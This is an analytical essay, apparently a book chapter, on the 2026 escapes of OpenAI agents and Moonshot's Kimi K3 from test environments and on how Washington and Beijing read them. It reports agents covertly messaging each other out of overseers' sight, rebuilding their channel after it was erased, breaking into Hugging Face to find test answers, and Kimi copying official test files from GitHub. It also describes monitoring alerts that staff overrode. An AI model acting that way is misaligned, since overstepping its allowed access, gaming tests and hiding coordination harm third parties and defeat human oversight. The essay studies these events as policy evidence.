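Rival governments would need someone they both trusted to decide whether the event had occurred, and the Chinese government might not accept an American nonprofit's ruling on an American company. Both governments would also have reasons to distort their forecasts, especially if a treaty tied restrictions to them. Officials could avoid this incentive by writing their conditional forecasts in private and comparing them with their own reactions after the next incident.

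## The AI agent escapes of 2026 and how Washington and Beijing read them

Before July 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to have published a forecast of what it would conclude from an AI breakout about the danger of the race, so outsiders have to infer how each interpreted the incident from what its officials said and did afterwards. There is a detailed record of the incident itself.

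### From an impossible spreadsheet task to a break-in

The first public account came from the victim, Hugging Face. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI system ran from start to finish over a weekend, in many thousands of actions. The system gained access to some internal datasets and login credentials, but the company found no tampering with the public models it hosts. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know whose model had carried it out.

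For five days, the incident looked like a crime someone had committed using AI. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the intruders were its own models, which it had been testing. The damage was the same, but the incident was now evidence about whether developers can control their systems.

In a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI traced the trouble to May. During training, an agent (a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools) received a spreadsheet task that required online files, although it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent repeatedly tried to get online and failed, but other agents soon began leaving each other notes in a shared service that supplied software packages. By late May some of them had reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed.

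In late June, agents taking a hacking test gained control of the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI's security staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the notes, and the tests resumed. Within about a day the agents had a new message board and were back online. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find answers to the test. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

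*OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) reports METR figures showing that 1,206 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged over 70,000 messages, and more than 700 took part in the attack. Most already had the correct answer to their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they had read about the test online and believed the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores. One agent wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized", then added that the goal was still the solution.

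Much of this account relies on OpenAI's own statements. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week excludes the warnings of May and June. Unlike the Soviet delegation in Vienna, however, OpenAI volunteered embarrassing facts about itself, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with them.

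### Lessons for security and lessons for alignment

OpenAI's technical report has one chapter on lessons for security and another on lessons for alignment, so supporters of either account can cite the same findings as support.

| What OpenAI found | On the misalignment account | On the security account |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating and probing became more common during training | Training taught the models to break rules | Faulty tasks rewarded it, and OpenAI can repair the tasks |
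| Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 percent of the test, but 93 percent of those discussed on the message board | Models that rarely give up turn to forbidden methods | OpenAI set tasks that may have no solution |
| Staff investigated an alert in June and let the test continue | People can't follow what hundreds of agents are doing | Staff failed at ordinary incident response |
| With ChatGPT's usual instructions and tools, attacks on infrastructure could become over 100 times rarer | The tendency is still there for other settings to bring out | Ordinary safeguards work |

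Worked out per task, the figures in the second row mean that a task no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up on the message board as one that some model had solved. This is strong evidence that impossible tasks triggered the agents' behavior, but it doesn't show whether the remedy is better tasks or models that stop when they should.

How reassuring the last row is depends on how much people use the models. If agents attacked infrastructure in one test run in 100, a hundredfold drop would reduce that to one in 10,000, but a million comparable runs would still produce about 100 attacks.

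OpenAI called the behavior misaligned and the incident a "warning shot" for the world, but also said it was an outlier that came from a rare combination of events. Outside experts disagreed more about the word "rogue" than about the facts. In Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says the agent had not gone rogue, because it cheated to do what someone had asked. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thinks the word fits if it means behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, not that the model had malicious goals of its own. Cris Thomas, a security specialist quoted by Muncaster, blames only the people who lowered the guardrails and kept the test running after the warnings.

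Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, does not fit neatly into either camp. He told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI should probably have cut its test environment off from the outside world completely. But he called the incident an inflection point, because models have become capable enough for a failed test to do real damage. Someone could accept the security account of what happened in July and still expect the misalignment account to be true of later systems.

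The UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents in some test runs exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. According to Scientific American, the institute had deliberately given agents internet access and turned off their developers' cybersecurity filters, and it had set up some of the prompts wrongly. The runs where agents overstepped unnecessarily are more useful for distinguishing between the accounts, because impossible tasks can't explain them. Poor oversight may still have played a part, since the institute had no purpose-built system for watching the tests as they ran.

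OpenAI's response is also informative, because it suggests that the company's managers thought something was wrong with the model as well as the test environment. On 25 July the company stopped training and running the research model behind most of the attack, along with every model derived from it. It put the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in restricted storage and delayed its most advanced training runs. A company that blamed only the test environment could have repaired it and kept using the model, without disrupting its own research. The response is weaker evidence than the cancellation of a product would have been, because the model was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and a company under scrutiny has reasons to look careful.

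### Kimi K3 and the open door

In August, Kimi K3, the newest model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got out of its test environment while the American startup Frontier Security was testing it on defensive cybersecurity tasks. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the model found it could reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then copied the test's official files and searched them for solutions.

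Nobody seriously disputed what the model had done, but they disagreed about who was at fault. Frontier had built its test environment with free software from the UK's AI Security Institute, and the network settings allowed some outside connections. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, accepted that there was a leak but said Kimi's use of it suggested weaker internal guardrails. The institute called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and pointed out that users have to configure the software themselves. Moonshot made no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

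Each party blamed somebody else's work, as self-interest would predict, but that doesn't make any of them wrong. The result required both the leak and a model disposed to use it. Testers would have to give American models the same open connection to find out whether Kimi is less restrained than they are. OpenAI's models had gone much further in July, though with some of their safeguards off.

Kimi's escape looks milder because it did not hack anyone. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports Frontier's reply that the American models in the summer's other breakouts were unreleased or had lowered safeguards, while anyone can already download Kimi. That availability matters because the hundredfold reduction OpenAI measured comes from instructions and tools it places around its model, and people who run a downloaded model choose their own.

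But Kimi is less capable than the best closed models. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, found that it completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one attempt out of ten, while they succeeded in six or seven. Observers should learn little from Kimi's escape if they think the danger comes from capability, and more if they think it comes from open access. Openness is the side question that divides people here, just as their views of safeguards divide them over a contained incident.

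### Washington's reading

A government's statements are weak evidence of what it believes. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a government is seriously worried about H. Almost any government would say that AI must stay under human control, perhaps with a probability of 0.9 if it is worried and 0.8 if it isn't, so hearing the statement raises the outsider's estimate only to about 0.33. A government might give up something valuable with a probability of 0.3 if it is worried and 0.05 if it isn't, so seeing it do so would raise the estimate from 0.3 to 0.72. This assumes the 0.05 already includes the chance that an unworried government would act for other reasons.

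American politicians interpreted the escapes differently. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives, citing the July breakout to support it. The bill would require large AI companies to have a technical way to throttle their systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Sponsoring a bill takes little commitment, but this one had sponsors from both parties, so a wish to embarrass the other side is unlikely to explain it.

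The administration talked more about China. In the same week, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that three American agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese firms on 8 September. China called the accusations groundless.

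At the White House summit later that month, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That reason is about interests, and it would make sense at a low probability of H, or at a fairly high one if he valued the lead enough. His remark a few days earlier that the feared things won't happen was about belief. Both are reasons to refuse guardrails, so we can't tell from his refusal which one decided it.

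In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised a different danger when he said people were using Chinese models in cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his view that an American lead is the best defence against such models, which he called "dangerous". China's state security minister had raised a similar concern about American models in September, writing about the threat they pose to Chinese infrastructure.

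A government that reads the incidents this way can become more alarmed and race harder. In the game where leadership is worth 10 and each state loses 20 in a disaster, a state slows down once it puts the risk of a shared disaster at 0.5. Suppose a summer of breakouts raises its estimate from 0.4 to 0.7. That alone would make it slow down. But the state also sees from the breakouts what a rival's AI could do to it, so suppose leadership is now worth 16. Racing then adds 8 to the state's share instead of 5, which raises the threshold to 0.8. The state's estimate of 0.7 is below that, so it keeps racing.

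The Commerce Department took Washington's most expensive action on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. It tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. The limits cost American companies sales and came at an awkward time for diplomacy, so they are good evidence that the administration thinks advanced AI is powerful and wants China to have less of it. But they give almost no indication of how likely the administration thinks a loss of control is.

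### Beijing's reading

Chinese state media interpreted the July incident differently. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading models that companies offer online, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Zhipu, on its own machines. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites an expert who says the episode exposed structural flaws in America's closed approach to AI.

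The facts are right, although the headline stretches them. Hugging Face credited GLM-5.2 with analyzing the record of the attack, not with stopping it. The company also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures". The Chinese model's role also interested American writers. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) came out three days earlier, and Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, used the model's role in an argument about how far the two countries rely on each other. The emphasis alone therefore doesn't prove a propaganda motive.

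The GLM-5.2 story has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for H, since a defender would find an open model useful whether or not the race ends badly. It is evidence on a separate question, whether openness makes AI safer, and China has a clear interest in the answer. The Global Times article cites figures showing that Chinese models made up 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, and it mentions reports that Washington was considering banning them. It is hard to tell belief from interest here, because a country whose companies give their models away has good reason to notice cases where doing so helps someone.

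Beijing's reaction to American warnings is a clearer case of source distrust. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown. Lim and Kok quote him as saying in the same essay that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger". Chinese officials who read both claims could easily conclude that an American company would issue the warning whether or not it was true, in order to keep China behind. For them, the warning would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and a complaint about fear-mongering, like the one the foreign ministry made that month, would be a natural response.

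A government that believed the warning could also naturally respond this way. Lim and Kok report that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it catching up. A slowdown that starts while China is behind might keep it behind. Amodei's position shows how someone can sincerely fear both the race and losing it. Such a person will ask for a slowdown only if the other side can't use it to get ahead.

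Eric Xu of Huawei, the Chinese technology company, offered a third explanation, suggesting that Chinese firms might need to speed up before they could feel the same risks. If he is right, the two sides disagree because they have different information, and the disagreement should shrink as Chinese laboratories build systems that can do what OpenAI's did. NIST's results make this plausible, since a company whose model usually fails a simulated attack is less likely to see one succeed by accident. However, Huawei sells AI chips and would profit from a faster pace.

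Xu's remedy is also risky, because a country that has to race to find out whether racing is dangerous may find out too late. American laboratories could share some of their experience instead, if Chinese officials trusted what they heard. Some of the evidence already seems to be available in China, since Kimi used GitHub to take a forbidden shortcut even though it was not a frontier model.

### Signs that the two sides were moving closer

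Several Chinese actions in 2026 look like responses to the same dangers that worried Americans. The government issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework and drafted export controls on AI hacking tools. Moonshot cut the cyber abilities of its new model. The table lists these with the other main actions of the year and gives the most likely motive for each, other than fear of losing control.

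| Act | Cost to whoever did it | Another motive that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shut down a research model and delayed training | Time in the race | Pressure from lawmakers and victims |
| Moonshot cut its new model's cyber abilities | Performance that customers might pay for | Staying welcome in foreign markets |
| China drafted export controls on AI hacking tools | None until they take effect, then some sales | Keeping useful tools out of rivals' hands |
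| China issued Framework 3.0 | Little by itself | Continuing an existing policy |
| The United States tightened chip limits | Chip sales and some goodwill | Keeping the lead |
| Both agreed on an incident channel | Very little so far | Avoiding a crisis between them |

Framework 3.0 is weaker evidence that the government learned from the breakouts than its date suggests. The first version, in 2024, already warned that AI might replicate itself and seek power, so the government may not have changed its estimate of the risk at all.

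The export controls and Moonshot's decision both concern what people might do with a capable hacking model. Someone who thinks models will always do as they're told could support both. These measures therefore bring China closer to the United States on policy, and perhaps on forecasts of cyberattacks, but they leave open whether the two countries agree about why the July breakout happened.

Moonshot's decision is the more interesting of the two because the company gave up something it could have sold. If Moonshot thought Kimi's behavior came only from a badly configured test, it would have had less reason to weaken the next model. But Washington was openly considering restrictions on Chinese models, and a company with foreign customers might have weakened its model for commercial reasons.

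### The incident channel and the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not set one up. On 20 September, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, Bessent announced that the dialogue had been established and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xi visited the White House four days later and urged safeguards, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that by 26 September the two governments had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications.

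The July breakouts came between the failed attempt in May and the agreement in September, so they may have changed minds. But Kimi K3 also came out in July and performed close to the best American models. The United States had expected to stay far ahead, so it now had a new reason to want news of Chinese accidents. Because both happened in the same month, we can't tell from the timing whether the agreement came from greater concern about the danger or from the shrinking American lead.

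The agreement did not require a shared view of the danger. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two leaders would jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Those words describe people doing harm with AI, whereas Xi's demand for human control also covers AI that escapes its makers. The White House said the leaders did agree to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News.

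Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that a notification system doesn't need strategic trust, because in setting one up the two sides acknowledge only that both are vulnerable. The emergency conventions after Chernobyl worked on the same principle.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would move the dialogue forward, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models. Such an exchange could matter more than the alerts, because it would give Chinese officials some of the experience that Xu thought Chinese companies lacked, and because each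 country could repeat the other's tests instead of relying on its press releases.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi reached a narrower agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent counted it among the main achievements of the trip. The two leaders did agree on what to do, but Xi had reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons with President Joe Biden in November 2024, so the breakouts contributed little to the idea. The agreement also doesn't require either country to build AI more slowly, and Bessent stressed that it had nothing to do with competition. Trump rejected global regulation at the same meeting, and disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

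Neither government appears to have published results from a session of the dialogue itself. Two days before the leaders met, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at a summit in Miami in mid-December.

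The missing details affect how much either side could learn from the channel. Suppose the chance of a serious breakout in the rival's laboratories in a given year is 60 percent if H is true and 20 percent if it is false. The rival honestly reports the same fixed share of its breakouts in both cases. A government that starts the year assigning H a probability of 0.5 would end it as follows.

| Share of serious breakouts that the rival reports | Probability of H after an alert | Probability of H after a year without one |
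|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| One in ten | 0.75 | 0.49 |

An alert is equally alarming in every row, but when the reporting rate is low, the absence of alerts is little reassurance. If the two governments never agree on what counts as serious, each can also assume a different reporting rate for the other in its calculations, and a year without alerts will reassure one of them much more than the other.

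The reporting rate depends on companies as well as governments. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was the missing element. In July, OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity in its own systems until six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. The leaders responsible for its incident response on 5 July had not understood that the agents were using a message board, so no official in Washington could have warned Beijing about it.
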